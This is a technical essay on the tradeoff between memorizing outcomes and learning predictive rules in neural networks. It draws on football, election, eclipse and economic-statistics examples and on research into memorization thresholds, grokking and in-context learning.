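At a hundred reports per match, the process model saves about 6,000 bits compared with base rates, and the table saves more than 57,000. If a network can use only one of them, memorizing the results is better. If it has already memorized them, adding a process model of this quality and size barely changes the total number of bits.

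Even this overstates the model's performance, since bookmakers know about injuries and line-ups, which 20 ratings can't capture. The 2019 paper also tested Elo-type ratings, which began in chess. Every team starts the season with the same rating. After each match, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was surprising. The difference between two teams' ratings, adjusted for home advantage, gives the probabilities for their next match. With the paper's main settings, a match between equally rated teams has probabilities of about 50 percent for a home win and 25 percent each for a draw and an away win.

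These ratings had an average loss of about 1.40 bits, saving about 49 bits over a full season. They would be worth adding to a table only if they took less than 2.5 bits per team to store. More refined ratings may not help much either. In the simulations in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), a method that also modeled how skills change over time lost its advantage over a simpler one as the results became noisier.

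More matches strengthen the case for a process model, but only for the parts of the model that carry over to them. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, collected five bookmakers' odds on 90,014 matches between 2012 and 2024. The average loss from the odds was about 1.45 bits per match. If the loss from base rates was 1.53 bits on those matches too, the odds would save more than 7,000 bits in total. Team ratings go out of date, so a network would have to keep storing new ones, which would use up some of that saving. The size of home advantage changes much less from league to league and year to year, and so does the tendency for draws to become rarer as the gap between the teams widens. A network can store such rules once and use them for all 90,014 matches.

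### Presidents and counties

The United States held its 60th presidential election in 2024. Most of these elections had two serious candidates, so recording each winner takes at most about one bit, and the whole list takes about 60. That is less than eight characters take up in an ordinary text file. A process model that predicted every winner correctly would have to fit into fewer than 60 bits to take less space than the list. A more realistic model might leave 0.7 bits of uncertainty per election, so it could save only 18 bits, before counting the bits needed to store the model. Storing one coefficient, such as the effect of economic growth on the governing party's vote, could use more than half of that saving.

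Counties are a much better subject for a model because there are about 3,100 of them and most vote the same way from one election to the next. Suppose one party wins 80 percent of the counties in an election, and 95 percent of counties vote for the same party as they did four years earlier. With the base rate alone, each result takes 0.72 bits to store, or about 2,240 bits for the election. A network that already has the previous results can use the rule that counties rarely change sides, which reduces this to 0.29 bits per county, or about 890 in all. The rule's single percentage takes perhaps 10 bits to state, and the rule saves about 1,350 bits at every election.

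This rule does not account for why people vote as they do. It also treats each county separately. Counties tend to swing together, so a rule that included the national swing would save more bits. What a network learned in this way could also help it forecast the presidency, since the same voters decide both. The incentive to model elections comes mainly from the thousands of obscure results rather than the 60 famous ones.

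### Eclipses

The twenty-first century has 224 solar eclipses in roughly 36,500 days. A table of whether each day has an eclipse takes about 2,000 bits to encode using this frequency alone.

Two regularities considerably shorten a list of a century's solar eclipses. Solar eclipses happen only at new moon, and there are about 1,240 new moons in a century. If their dates are known, recording which ones bring an eclipse takes about 840 bits. The pattern also repeats after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. One cycle takes about 150 bits to store, and repeating it gives all but a handful of the century's eclipses. This method combines recall and modeling, since a short table supplies the pattern and a rule extends it to dates that the table doesn't contain.

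A calculation from the motions of the moon and sun takes more bits to state because it has to include the orbits and starting positions, but the number of bits stays the same over any period. Five thousand years contain about 12,000 solar eclipses, and a table of their dates would take roughly 100,000 bits. Since h1 is close to zero, the calculation needs no accompanying table, and repeating the dates in more texts doesn't give recall an advantage.

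A short rule helps a network only if the network can carry it out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds this condition into the two-part code by considering only programs that finish within a time limit. The length of the best such program, in bits, measures the structure in the data, and the remaining bits measure what is unpredictable with that much computation. Yudkowsky's list of hashes is an extreme case, since no feasible program can recover the texts that were hashed. Eclipse dates could also be partly unpredictable for a network that had too few steps to compute each one. Such a network would be better off with a table of dates, just as it is for football.

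### First and later reports

A prequential code encodes each item with a model trained only on the items before it, so unlike the two-part code, it shows when during training these bits add to the code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a message from Alice to Bob, who start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice encodes a block of data using her network's current predictions. Bob decodes the block, and both train their networks on it before Alice encodes the next one. Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice without her sending any parameters.

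Suppose the network memorizes an outcome perfectly after one report. If it forecasts from base rates alone, its loss is h0 bits at the first report of each event and zero afterwards, so the total over N events is N·h0, the same as for the table. If it has to learn a process model, its loss is h1 bits at each first report, plus K bits in total from its poorer early forecasts. This adds up to K + N·h1, the same as for a model and a table together. Similarly, the 2019 paper left out the first half of each season because the Elo ratings were still settling, and a network that learned the ratings from results would have extra loss during those months.

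Yang and colleagues study the regret, which is the prequential total minus the finished network's loss on the same data. In their experiments with two standard image datasets, regret had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. The idealized calculation may explain why. If each event has one report and the network has only base rates and a table, then after training its loss is zero on the events it has stored and h0 bits on a new event, so the gap is h0. Its regret per event is also h0.

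Recall can't help with the first report of an event, so a lower loss there has to come from better forecasting. If each event is reported n times, first reports make up 1/n of all reports. With a hundred reports per match, replacing base rates with forecasts as good as the bookmaker's would reduce the average loss on reported outcomes by only 0.0016 bits. A network could therefore have a very low training loss on match reports and still be a poor forecaster.

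Texts report some events far more often than others, and this affects how much reward there is for forecasting each one. Suppose the World Cup final has 10,000 reports and 999 obscure matches have one each. First reports are then about 9 percent of the total, and all but one of them concern the obscure matches, so the final provides almost none of the reward for predicting results even though it supplies most of the text about them.

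Developers usually shuffle their data, so the first report a network trains on may not be the earliest. It may first learn who won in 2022 from a quiz book. If developers test the network on a random set of held-out documents, these will mostly contain further reports of events it has already trained on, so a low loss on unseen text is also weak evidence of forecasting. But real networks generally need more than one report to store an outcome. If a network needs ten, forecasting helps to some extent in predicting each of those ten, and the relevant share is closer to 10/n.

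### Costs that the totals leave out

The calculation assumes that the predictor always knows which event a report is about. A real network has to work this out from phrases such as "that night in Lusail" or "Messi's last chance", and then find the right entry in its memory. If every entry needs its own label, distinguishing 380 matches takes about 8.6 bits per label, several times as much as the result itself. Adding this cost to the table changes the break-even point. The table then beats base rates when

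n > 1 + 8.6/1.53 ≈ 6.6

so it begins to pay at the seventh report instead of the second. The condition for adding a process model to the table stays the same, because the labels cost as much with the model as without it.

Labels can take fewer bits than this. For a complete league season, a network could store the results in a fixed order by home and away team, without separate labels, but most events don't form such a regular list. A process model also has to recognize the teams, but labels for 20 teams take only about 86 bits in total, compared with about 3,300 bits for 380 matches.

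The totals also count only the bits saved on the outcome. Knowing how strong two teams are helps a network predict whether the reporter will write "shock" or "routine", how many goals there were and what the manager said about the next match. Memorizing the winner's name helps less with these details, so a process model saves additional bits on them, even in later reports.

A more basic problem is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch, lowers only the log loss, which corresponds to L(D|H). It doesn't account for L(H), so it doesn't minimize description length. L(H) is also hard to measure for a network. Yang and colleagues note that a two-part code has to round the parameters, and that the chosen precision affects the balance between the two parts. Researchers disagree about whether a preference for simple descriptions can explain the behavior of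 networks with enough capacity to memorize all their training data.

Developers fix the number of parameters before training begins, and a network gains nothing by leaving some unused. If it has room to store every result, a process model that would shrink the table of results doesn't lower the loss on later reports. Using fewer bits helps only when capacity is scarce, because bits used to store football results are then unavailable for predicting something else.

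## How often an outcome must be repeated before a network stores it

No fixed number of repetitions is always enough for a network to store a match result. Whether the network stores it depends on how often the result appears compared with everything else in the training text, because the network's capacity is limited. In a network trained on web text, the capacity that holds a third-division score could instead hold a chemical formula or a rule of French spelling, either of which might lower the total loss more.

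### Capacity as a budget

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, treat the information a model can keep about its training data as a limited amount that rules and separate facts must share. They cite research from 2025 by Xinran Gu and colleagues, who compared a network of limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that will fit. An item's weight is the number of bits the network needs to store it, and its value is the number of bits of log loss that storing it saves over the whole training text.

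When each fact is small compared with a network's capacity, the network does best by first storing the facts that save the most bits in predicting text per bit of storage. A match result that takes 1.5 bits to store also saves about 1.5 bits each time a text reports it, so the saving per bit stored is about equal to the number of reports. The same is true of an exact score, which might take 4 bits to store and save 4 bits per report. If the network also has to store a label for each match, a result needs several times as many reports to be worth storing, as in the calculation for a football season.

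The rest of the text also offers savings, but with diminishing returns. A network's first bits of capacity go to common words and basic grammar, and later ones to rarer matters that save less. Let F(M) be the lowest average loss per token that a network with capacity M can reach on this other text. Gu and colleagues proved that the best use of the capacity includes a fact only when the fact appears more often than a certain frequency. If facts of this kind make up a small part of the training text, the condition is roughly

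f > −F′(M)

where f is the number of times the fact appears per token of text, and −F′(M) is the loss per token that one more bit of capacity would save elsewhere. The frequency at which the two sides are equal is the memorization threshold. A network that stored a fact below it would be giving up something more useful.

To see how the threshold depends on the size of the network, Gu and colleagues used a regularity that many researchers have found in language models, which is that loss falls as a power of model size:

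F(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

C is the loss that remains however large the network is, and A and α are constants. Differentiating gives

−F′(M) = αA / M^(α+1)

so the threshold falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). With α at 0.283, a network ten times larger has a threshold about 19 times lower. Part of this comes from having ten times as much room. The rest comes from the fact that the larger network has already removed about half of the loss that the smaller one could still have removed, so an additional bit has less left to save.

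The threshold is a frequency rather than a count. If developers train a network for twice as long on the same mixture of text, every fact appears twice as many times, but so does everything it competes with. Suppose the threshold is one report in every 10 billion tokens. An outcome then needs 100 reports in a training run of 1 trillion tokens and 1,000 in a run of 10 trillion. If the developers also make the network ten times larger for the longer run, the outcome needs about 52 reports.

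### Three thousand exposures without learning

Gu and colleagues tested the theory by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, had almost zero accuracy on the facts in them after about 3,000 exposures to each one. Accuracy rose quickly above a critical share of biographies. It also jumped when the researchers kept the mixture the same and increased the size of the model past a critical point.

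The jump is easy to explain if all the biographies are equally frequent, because they then reach the threshold together. With match reports, by contrast, a larger network would learn the results of well-known matches first and then those of more obscure ones.

Gu and colleagues measured the threshold in models of several sizes and found a best-fit exponent of 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, a network ten times larger has a threshold 14 times lower, instead of 19. The agreement is reasonably good, because the theory assumes that a network uses its capacity perfectly, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The measurements don't show that the same exponent holds for models thousands of times larger.

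Earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had made memorization look simpler, as if it depended only on capacity and repetition. They trained models on invented facts alone and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports a similar capacity for small models. With embedding parameters (the numbers that represent individual tokens) included in the count, capacity rose from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per parameter as the number of facts increased, and it was at least 2.0 with 1,560 or more facts.

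A match result with its label takes about 10 bits, so 14 billion bits would hold 1.4 billion results. A large model therefore has room for third-division scores, but fails to store them because it uses its capacity for other text. This also explains how 1,000 exposures could be enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models had nothing else worth storing, while 3,000 were useless in the mixture with web text.

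An older experiment shows the same competition within a set of artificial facts. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on facts that occurred at different frequencies. BERT recalled about 80 percent of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. In another experiment, every fact appeared just once in the training text, and BERT memorized all the facts that followed a general pattern and about 80 percent of the exceptions. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the second clearly shows that BERT doesn't always need 15 copies of a fact to memorize it.

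The researchers then added ten copies of each exception. BERT learned the exceptions perfectly, but its accuracy on the facts that followed the pattern fell to about 90 percent. In football terms, repeating the upsets made the network forget some of the expected results. The pattern should let the network store expected results using little capacity, but each one probably still took some, and storing the repeated exceptions now reduced training error more per bit.

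### Frequency and recall in larger models

Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in most large models' training data, so Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that lists each subject's Wikipedia page views. Using page views as a proxy for frequency, they found that larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, again roughly in line with a power law. Page views are a loose proxy because the threshold depends on how much has been written about a subject, and many people may read about a subject that has few texts, such as an actor who has just died.

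*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues found that models' stored knowledge was reliable only for popular entities. Both findings concern how prominent an entity is, which is not quite the same as how often a model was exposed to an outcome. For example, thousands of documents mention a football club without giving the score of its match in a particular week in 1987.

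Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and automatically checked the titles, authors, dates and other details. The number of published works per topic ranged from fewer than 50 to millions. Among 16 models from four families, the number of parameters and the number of works on the topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in the quality of the references, and 74 to 94 percent within single families.

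Quality rose along a smooth S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and the number of works on a topic, without the sudden jump that appeared with invented biographies. We would expect this if each topic contains both famous and obscure papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, making a model ten times larger raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. The smaller figure may understate the effect of repetition, because additional works on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, as Smith and colleagues point out. Ten times as many works therefore means much less than ten times as many exposures to any one reference.

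They also suggest a mechanism other than packing. A network can represent more facts than it has dimensions if the representations overlap, but each fact then interferes with the others. Recall succeeds when a fact's signal is strong enough to stand out from this interference. More exposures strengthen the signal, and a larger network has less interference. Under this account, a rare fact may leave a faint trace in the network instead of nothing. The data fit this account but do not rule out others.

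The order of the training data may matter too. In experiments from *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), recall of facts learned early in training fell almost to zero as the model memorized later ones. This could explain why networks recall rare facts so poorly. A network may store a third-division result when it trains on the only report of it, then overwrite it long before training ends. Reports of a World Cup final appear throughout training and keep restoring the memory.

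*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model stores fewer of them than its capacity would permit. The shortfall is larger when a few facts are very common and most are rare. The model evidently wastes some capacity on facts that don't fit, which an ideal learner would ignore.

To address this, they remove some of the training data, using only the training loss to decide what to remove. They aim to limit the number of facts and make the frequencies more even. On a labeled Wikipedia corpus, a model with 110 million parameters trained this way memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

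Pursuing the same two aims with match reports would have opposite effects on forecasting. Dropping obscure matches would remove many of the first reports, which are the ones where forecasting helps. Dropping repeated reports of the final would make first reports a larger share of what was left. Ye and colleagues were trying to improve recall, and a developer who wanted a good forecaster might remove different documents.

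### What recall leaves uncovered

Writers will keep mentioning the result of a World Cup final as long as people care about football, but a third-division match may get only one report in a local paper, a line in a results service and an entry on a statistics site. Similarly, textbooks repeat the winner of a presidential race for generations, while the winner of a county surveyor race may appear only in the official count and one short news item.

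Smith and colleagues ranked 65,026 scholarly concepts by frequency and found that frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to the power of 1.23. If reports of football matches followed the same curve, the most reported match would have about 4,900 times as many reports as the thousandth. The true curve for football could be steeper or flatter.

There is a simple way to estimate how much of this tail a network has never seen. Take a report at random from the collection and set it aside. If it was the only report of its event, nothing left in the collection gives the outcome. The chance of this happening is

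events with exactly one report / total number of reports

The same fraction estimates the chance that a new report from the same source will concern an event missing from the collection. Statisticians call this Good–Turing estimation, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala have used it to analyze hallucination, in which a language model states plausible falsehoods. A network can't recall an outcome that its training text didn't include, so if it names a winner anyway, the answer is at best a forecast.

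Suppose a collection has one match with 10,000 reports, 100 matches with 100 reports each and 10,000 matches with one report each. Each group contributes 10,000 reports. Matches reported only once account for 10,000 of the 30,000 reports, so about a third of new reports from the same source would concern a match that the network had never seen.

This assumes that the network stores an outcome after a single report. If it needs n* reports, where n* is the memorization threshold as a count, the same calculation applies to a larger group of events. Setting aside one report leaves too few whenever the event had n* or fewer to begin with. The share of reports that the network can't predict by recall is therefore the share about events with at most n* reports. If n* is 200 in the example, that is 20,000 out of 30,000 reports, or two thirds. The network would have stored only one of the 10,101 results,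 but it could still predict the winner by recall in a third of all reports.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that new reports come from the same pool as the old ones. This holds for documents that developers have held back from the same period, but not for next month's news, because the training data contains no reports of those matches. The fraction also depends on how the developers treat copies. A wire service may supply the same account of a match to 200 newspapers, and if the developers remove duplicates, the network sees that account once instead of 200 times.

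### Economic figures that models remember

Economic statistics are a good test of recall for real outcomes because official agencies regularly publish thousands of figures, and the press covers some much more than others. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for American figures from 1990 to September 2023, just before its knowledge cutoff, giving it only the name of the series and the date.

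GPT-4o's answers for the unemployment rate over 33 years were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, closer than any economist could have forecast. Its average error was 0.04 points for inflation and 0.15 for quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Agencies publish the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point, so if GPT-4o also answered to a tenth, every mistake was at least 0.1 and at least 70 percent of its unemployment answers were exactly right.

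Payroll figures show a sharper divide between remembered and forgotten outcomes. GPT-4o's average error was 0.00 percent over the 108 months from October 2014, but 66 percent over the whole period since 1990, which implies about 90 percent for the earlier months. It still seems to have kept a rough idea of the older figures, because it correctly said whether the figure was above 200 in 96 percent of months over the whole period. The threshold of 200 suggests that the series is the monthly change in thousands of jobs. Such changes are sometimes close to zero, and a small miss then gives a very large percentage error.

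GPT-4o's average error on the daily close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 0.61 percent over 8,488 trading days. The index usually moves by less than one percent in a day, so a model could get this close without having memorized each close, by knowing roughly where the index stood that week. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested dates after its training cutoff, whose closes GPT-4o could not have memorized, and supplied the two previous closes, the error was 0.64 percent.

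The direction of the daily change is better evidence of recall. GPT-4o got the direction right 81 percent of the time before the cutoff, compared with 54 percent afterwards, even when it was given the two previous closes. For the Nasdaq Composite, it was right only 69 percent of the time before the cutoff. Among individual companies, recall was stronger for prominent stocks and for recent dates. These results fit a threshold that depends on frequency, though the researchers did not count how many texts report each price.

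Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 similar questions about data going back to the 1940s. They asked for each quarterly figure ten times and averaged the answers. The averages followed unemployment and consumer price inflation closely. For GDP and industrial production, they captured the broad rise and fall over the business cycle but missed most of the swings from one quarter to the next.

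The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, which measures the typical size of a mistake but gives more weight to large ones.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

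The improvement may come from the internet having far more text about recent decades, but Crane and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this explanation because the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s. A model that remembered only a smoothed version of each series would make larger errors in volatile periods, even with the same amount of text about every decade.

Volatility may also explain why some series are easier to recall than others. Unemployment changes slowly, so a network that has stored a few values for each year can fill in the quarters between them. GDP growth can jump from 4 percent to 1 percent and back, so the network has to store each quarter separately. It is harder to explain why GPT-4o recalled GDP growth much more accurately in one study than Claude did in the other. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the wording of the prompts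 may be responsible.

GDP has another complication, which is that the reported figure changes. The government publishes a first estimate soon after the quarter ends and revises it later, sometimes by a large amount. News stories give the first estimate, later histories and databases give the revised figure, and many texts leave unclear which one they use. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the answers behaved like a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the weights were 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure.

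For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points on first estimates and 1.07 points on revised figures, which makes sense if most of the exposures came from news coverage. The blending could mean that the network stored a value between the two, or that it stored both and sometimes gave the wrong one. Because the results are averages of ten answers, they would look much the same either way.

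They found tentative signs of a similar blur between neighboring quarters. For a given level of growth, the model's estimate tended to be higher when the next quarter's growth was unexpectedly strong, even though the model had been instructed to ignore later information. A person who remembers that the economy was booming around 1984, but not the quarterly figures, would make the same kind of mistake. A smoothed curve takes far fewer bits to store than a list of exact values, so it may be what a network keeps when the individual figures are repeated too rarely to be stored.

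Recall also weakened just before the knowledge cutoff, with errors roughly doubling over the final year for most of the series. Crane and colleagues suggest this is because press releases and news stories appear at once, but books and academic papers take months or years. A figure that is one month old at the cutoff has therefore had little time to be repeated, but a model trained two years later may reproduce it exactly. For an outcome that few people write about, the effective cutoff could be well before the official one.

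### A combined rule for forecasting and storage

A process model also takes up capacity, which leaves less for stored facts. Xu and colleagues divide the information a network keeps into reusable rules, facts that no rule supplies, and a record of which examples were in the training set. Together these can't exceed the network's capacity. Under their result, a network that must accept every true fact and no more than one in 1,000 plausible false ones needs at least 10 bits per fact, if true facts are rare among the possibilities.

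Xu and colleagues tested the tradeoff with networks trained on artificial facts, each made of three symbols that link one entity to another by some relation. A rule combined two basic facts into a derived one. They compare this to inferring that Carol is Alice's grandmother because Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. They varied the share of derived facts in the training data while keeping the number of basic facts the same. They then set a cutoff low enough for the network to accept every true fact and counted the false ones it also accepted. Small and medium-sized networks generally accepted the fewest false facts when the share was intermediate, while large ones were less sensitive to the mixture. Networks of a given size also accepted more false facts as the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 to 6,400. This is indirect evidence that rules and facts compete, because Xu and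 colleagues did not measure how many bits went to each.

For reported outcomes, combining the threshold with the calculation of the four totals gives an idealized result. It rests on the assumptions that the network uses its capacity as well as possible, that labels take no bits, and that a process model's only benefit is better prediction of the outcome.

As before, N is the number of events, n is the number of reports of each, h0 and h1 are the average losses from base rates and from the process model, and K is the number of bits needed to state that model. If an outcome needs n* reports to be worth storing, then one bit of capacity must be able to save n* bits of loss on other text. That is the price of a bit. When n is below n*, the network doesn't store the outcomes, and the process model reduces the loss in every report:

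- bits saved on the outcomes: N·n·(h0 − h1)
- bits given up elsewhere: n*·K

The process model is worth having when the savings are greater, which means that

K < (n/n*)·N·(h0 − h1)

When n is above n*, the network stores the outcomes, and the process model only makes them more compact. The model frees N·(h0 − h1) bits and takes up K, so it saves space when K < N·(h0 − h1), as in the earlier calculation. The two conditions agree at n = n*. More reports therefore strengthen the case for a process model up to the memorization threshold and make no difference beyond it.

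Consider 100 league seasons of 380 matches, or 38,000 matches in all. Suppose each has 20 reports and an outcome needs 100 to be worth storing. Knowledge as good as a bookmaker's saves 0.16 bits per match, so the limit is

K < (20/100) × 38,000 × 0.16 = 1,216 bits

Rating every team in every season takes about 60 bits per season, or 6,000 bits in total, which is well over the limit. The ratings would save about 122,000 bits across all the reports, but the same capacity would save 600,000 bits on other text.

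A more general rule could still be worthwhile. Suppose it favors the team that is higher in the league, using positions given earlier in the report, and saves 0.05 bits per match. The limit for this rule is 380 bits, and stating the rule might take 50 bits. The best network would learn the rule but not the ratings, and it would store none of the results.

Some events are reported more often than others, so each event contributes its own n/n*, capped at 1. The limit on K is the sum of these contributions multiplied by h0 − h1. If n* is 100, a World Cup final with 10,000 reports contributes 1, and a match with 20 reports contributes 0.2. Five such matches, with 100 reports in total, therefore do as much to justify a process model as the final does.

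A larger network has a lower threshold, which helps both methods. If the network in the example were ten times larger and n* fell by a factor of 14, an outcome would need about seven reports instead of 100. The limit on K would rise to 6,080 bits, just enough for the team ratings. But the network would also store all 38,000 results, so the ratings would save space without improving its predictions of those matches.

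## When training finds a rule instead of storing each case

The calculations so far describe a network that uses its capacity as well as possible. To test whether real networks learn a rule once it takes less capacity than storing each case, researchers need tasks where they know the rule and can count the cases. The first clear results came from arithmetic tables.

### Delayed generalization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 90 + 10 gives 3. They listed every equation for an operation such as division, trained a network on half of them and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. A network that had only stored the training equations would do no better than chance on the others.

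For division modulo 97, the network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It did hardly better than chance on the test equations until about step 100,000, and got nearly all of them right only after close to a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking".

A shortage of capacity can't explain why the network went on to learn the rule. Half the table is 4,656 equations, and each answer takes 6.6 bits, so storing them all takes about 31,000 bits. The network had about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that represent tokens. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold 1.4 million bits, more than 40 times as many as needed.

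With fewer training equations, networks still reached 100 percent on the test equations, but they took much longer. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table for one operation, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median training time by 40 to 50 percent. Networks never generalized on some other operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even with 95 percent of the table, they only memorized the training equations within the 100,000 steps allowed. So a network will not necessarily find a rule just because it is short in ordinary notation.

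### Why storage loses as cases accumulate

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the switch to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large parameters:

total loss = average log loss + (c/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way. Suppose the network contains two mechanisms that both give the right answers, one from storage and one from the rule. If the rule produces the same confidence with smaller parameters, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers. Networks learn the stored answers faster, however, so accuracy on new examples improves late.

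Which mechanism needs smaller parameters depends on the number of examples. Each new example is one more thing to store, but a correct rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues infer that there is a critical dataset size at which the two mechanisms are equally efficient. With fewer examples storage wins, and with more the rule does. This is the earlier comparison between a table and a process model, with the size of the parameters taking the place of bits. If an exact rule takes K bits and each stored answer takes h0 bits, the break-even point is

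N = K / h0

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" mainly studied networks trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence as the number of examples grew. In networks that relied on the rule for addition, the number of examples did not affect how large the parameters had to be.

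The theory also predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to storing each case if it continued training on a small part of the same data. Nobody had reported this effect before, and experiments then confirmed it. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on new sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, whatever the strength of the weight decay. The network lost the rule even though the smaller dataset contained nothing new and the rule already gave the right answer to every example in it.

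They also looked for networks that combined the rule with stored cases, which the theory allows but does not require. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clear partial generalization, including one that got 83 percent of new sums right. This shows that such mixtures exist, but not that they are common.

Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 examples. The answers to 1,500 sums contain about 10,000 bits. If the size of the parameters were an exact measure of bits, the network would need nearly 10,000 bits to store the rule for addition modulo 113, which a programmer could write in a dozen characters. This conversion is very rough, but it suggests that the earlier values of K, such as 60 bits for a season's team ratings, are far too low for a real network. A language model may be able to reuse mechanisms it learned for other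 purposes, which would reduce the number of bits it needs.

### When the data exceeds capacity

A network may also run out of room. To measure how much room there is, Morris and colleagues trained networks on strings with no pattern at all. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. No rule can help with such a string, so any saving must come from storage:

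bits stored = bits in the strings − bits needed to encode them with the trained network

They repeated this with increasing numbers of strings. The number of bits stored rose and then leveled off, and they took the plateau as the network's capacity, which gave the figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. When they doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

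Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text, split into 64-token pieces with duplicates removed. A network could store a small dataset almost completely. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The researchers mention the theory that a network unable to store each piece separately has to share information among them, and that this sharing produces general patterns. With the largest datasets, networks could complete passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so the correct completions came from general prediction rather than storage.

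In modular division, the network learned the rule even though it had enough capacity to store the table dozens of times over, whereas in the web-text experiments, generalization began when capacity ran out. Large language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. It can store only a tiny part of its training text, so whether it stores a particular result depends on the memorization threshold.

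The patterns networks learned from web text may not include any forecasting. Spelling, grammar and common phrases save bits in every piece of text, and the measurements don't separate these savings from those due to better predictions of how events turn out.

### Storing tasks or learning to solve them

Reports from one football season all reflect how strong each team was that year. A network could store these strengths for each past season and recognize which season a text is about. It could also estimate them from results given earlier in the text, which would work for future seasons too.

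Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version of this choice in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each training sequence had up to 16 examples. Each example had eight numbers and a target, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The weights stayed the same throughout a sequence, and each set of weights counted as one task. To predict the next target, the network had to work out the weights from the examples so far. Doing this without any change to the network's parameters is a form of in-context learning.

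The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in training, M, and compared the network with two ideal predictors. One stores all M tasks and averages them, giving each a share proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no stored tasks and does best on new ones.

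When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the predictor with stored tasks and did poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the predictor with stored tasks below that threshold but closer to ridge regression above it, so repetition does not always favor recall.

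Above the threshold, the network did not reach the lowest possible training loss, since stored tasks would have predicted the training sequences slightly better. Limited storage probably doesn't fully explain this. A network of this shape has about 1.6 million parameters by the usual formula, which could hold nearly 6 million bits. Storing 16,384 tasks takes 131,000 numbers, or about 650,000 bits at five bits each. But the network would also have to compare every sequence with all those tasks in only eight layers, which may be too much computation. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold and that more layers or wider ones raised it.

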